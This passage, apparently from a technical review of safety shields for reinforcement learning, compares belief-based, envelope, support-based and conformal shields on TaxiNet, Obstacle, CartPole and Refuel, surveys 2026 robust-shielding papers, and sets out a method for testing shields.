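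- In CartPole, a cart balances a pole for 15 steps, with 82 states and 82 observations.
- In Refuel, a vehicle crosses a grid with limited fuel for 30 steps, with 344 states and 29 observations. Scarbro and Mangal changed an existing version so that the sensors no longer reveal whether the vehicle has crashed or still has fuel.

A neural network trained without a shield chose the actions. When a shield blocked its choice, the system took a random allowed action, and when nothing was allowed, the run ended and was counted as stuck. Scarbro and Mangal ran each setting 200 times and tried nine values of β, from 0.5 to 0.95, for every shield with a threshold.

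The "current observation" shield ignores the history, and the "single belief" shield uses the ordinary belief with the estimated error rates. The "sampled beliefs" shield tracks up to 500 possible beliefs instead of the envelope, which is faster but can miss the worst ones. The cells give the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, at the β with the fewest failures. For each run, the test drew the sensor's true error rates at random from the intervals.

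| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |
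| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too many supports |

The next table uses the β with the most safe runs instead. The support-based shield has no β, so its results are the same.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 64 / 0 / 36 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| Single belief | 36 / 1 / 63 | 30 / 28 / 42 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
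| Sampled beliefs | 39 / 1 / 60 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 | too slow | too slow |

On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly matters because each observation nearly identifies the state. On Obstacle and TaxiNet, the support-based shield stops almost every run because it does not use the probability of each state. On TaxiNet, no set of possible states is safe enough for this shield to allow any action.

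A shield that allows no actions can't cause a crash, so its 9 percent failure rate on TaxiNet needs another explanation. The failed runs may have begun in the failure state. That would also fit the low failure rates on Obstacle and CartPole, and would mean that no shield could have prevented a few percent of the TaxiNet failures.

The envelope had fewer failures than the single belief, partly because more of its runs got stuck before they could fail. In the first table, 5.5 percent of all Obstacle runs failed with the envelope and 16 percent with the single belief. The relative difference was much smaller among runs that didn't get stuck, where 28 percent failed with the envelope and 34 percent with the single belief.

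The results also make each shield look somewhat better than it is, because the same 200 runs were used both to choose β and to report the failure rate. On TaxiNet, the envelope's failure rate was 25.5 percent at β = 0.90 but 34 percent at the stricter 0.95, a difference that is probably mostly noise.

Scarbro and Mangal also searched for error rates within the intervals that caused as many failures as possible. With these, the envelope failed in 27 percent of TaxiNet runs and the single belief in 37.5 percent. But in further TaxiNet runs with intervals of different widths, the lowest failure rates were 27 percent for the envelope and 29.5 percent for the single belief. The envelope got stuck in 19.5 percent of those runs, and the single belief in 0.5 percent. The case for the envelope is therefore weak on TaxiNet. It is stronger on Obstacle, if the designer can accept that most runs stop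 early.

The Refuel results show why the failure rate alone is a poor measure of a shield. With the shield that uses only the current observation, 97 percent of runs finished safely, 3 percent failed and none got stuck. The shield that uses a single belief avoided nearly all failures but left over a third of the runs stuck.

They also tested a conformal shield, which replaces the network's single output with a set of likely states and blocks an action if it is unsafe in any of them. On a simulated version of TaxiNet, this shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. The envelope failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent.

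Computing time also limits the choice. On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. A single belief seems the sensible default, with the envelope reserved for small models whose sensors leave many states possible.

The next table compares the envelope's guarantee with the measured share of runs that didn't fail, counting stuck runs as not failing.

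| System | β | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 |
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 |
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.660 |
| Obstacle, 25 steps | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| Obstacle, 25 steps | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.88 |
| Obstacle, 25 steps | 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.94 |

The guarantee held in every case but was too weak to be very useful. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that TaxiNet fails because the task is hard, since the camera image is often consistent with several positions. That may be right, but without bounds on the minimal risk, we can't tell whether a better policy would fail in 20 percent of runs or 2 percent.

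### Shields that learn transition probabilities

Three papers from 2026 deal with unknown transition probabilities. Their methods all assume that the learner observes the state, or at least the part that matters for safety, because they count how often an action in one state leads to another state. These transitions can't be counted directly when the states are hidden.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds Clopper–Pearson intervals from a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with 95 percent confidence in the whole model. Shields built on the estimated probabilities alone often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the method could construct them. In one version of Pacman,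 the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the threshold. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the measured safety levels are rough estimates.

The paper also points out that data alone can never prove a transition impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each one. If that minimum is 0.01, 299 samples without a particular transition are enough to rule it out with 95 percent confidence.

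*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from a fixed dataset using Hoeffding's inequality and assumes that the possible transitions are known in advance. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented the learner from producing unsafe policies in most cases, and it improved performance most when data were scarce. The shield does not account for risk already taken during the run.

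Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent is learning and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. They let the agent take random actions on 5 percent of steps without consulting the shield, because a cautious shield could otherwise prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to update it. The agent learns more this way, but the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

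The default shield looks 100 steps ahead and allows a risk of 5 percent. By exact calculation, the final policies in five environments were unsafe 8.3, 4.5, 3.6, 0 and 3.9 percent of the time. The highest rate was for avoiding another aircraft, where few actions met the limit and the shield mostly allowed actions nearly as safe as the safest one.

Recomputing the shield more often didn't reliably improve safety. With an update every 250 episodes, the aircraft policy was unsafe in 12.9 percent of episodes, compared with 7 percent for an update every 2,000. In an environment where the agent flies close to a gravity well, the policy was unsafe in 0 percent of episodes with the more frequent updates and 8.2 percent with the less frequent ones.

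The look-ahead mattered more there. The policy near the gravity well was unsafe in 47.1 percent of episodes with a look-ahead of 6 steps, and in 1.5 percent with 200. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, it took the risky road and was unsafe 40.1 percent of the time, but with 100 steps or more it took the safe road.

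A designer could use these methods with hidden states by installing extra sensors during trials to record the true state, then removing them. The trial data would give intervals for both transition and observation probabilities. The shield could then compute the worst-case risk of a fixed fallback controller, as with the scanning policies above, without searching for the best policy under every possible model.

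### How to test a shield

A useful test has five parts:

1. Run the same agent with several thresholds. Choose the threshold with one set of runs and report its results from a new set.
2. Count failures, stuck runs and safe runs separately. If the shield imposes a fallback action when nothing passes, count how often that happens and continue the run.
3. Report the lower and upper bounds on the minimal risk at the start, and on the risk of each blocked action, to separate dangerous actions from undecided ones.
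4. Change the model's probabilities one at a time and then together, within what the data permit. Keep the shield's own model unchanged, and measure what happens in the altered system.
5. Compare the certified risk with the measured failure rate, including its confidence interval.

The next table does this for a robot at the fork that takes a branch as soon as the shield allows it. The shield tests each action separately and always assumes an accuracy of 0.9. With exact values, both bounds on the minimal risk at the start are 0.0361.

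| λ | Stuck | Failures if the accuracy is 0.9 | Failures if it is 0.85 | Failures if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 10.9% | 15.9% | 20.8% |

The run with λ = 0.03 has no failures only because it never starts. With λ = 0.10, the failure rate exceeds the threshold even when the model is right, because the risks of the scan and the branch add up. A risk budget would prevent this, but it wouldn't correct the errors in the other columns.

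A measured failure rate well below the certified risk can mean that the bound is loose or that the agent is cautious. A rate clearly above it points to an error in the model, the belief update or the rule for adding up risk. If the simulator uses the same model as the shield, tests can reveal only the last two kinds of error, so the designer also needs to test with altered models and on the real system.

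More runs make the comparison more informative. With λ = 0.05 and a true risk of 0.0361, 200 runs would produce about 7 failures. That result would only show that the risk is below about 0.065, which is above λ. A large model error is easier to find. If the scanner were right only 80 percent of the time, 200 runs would produce about 17 failures.
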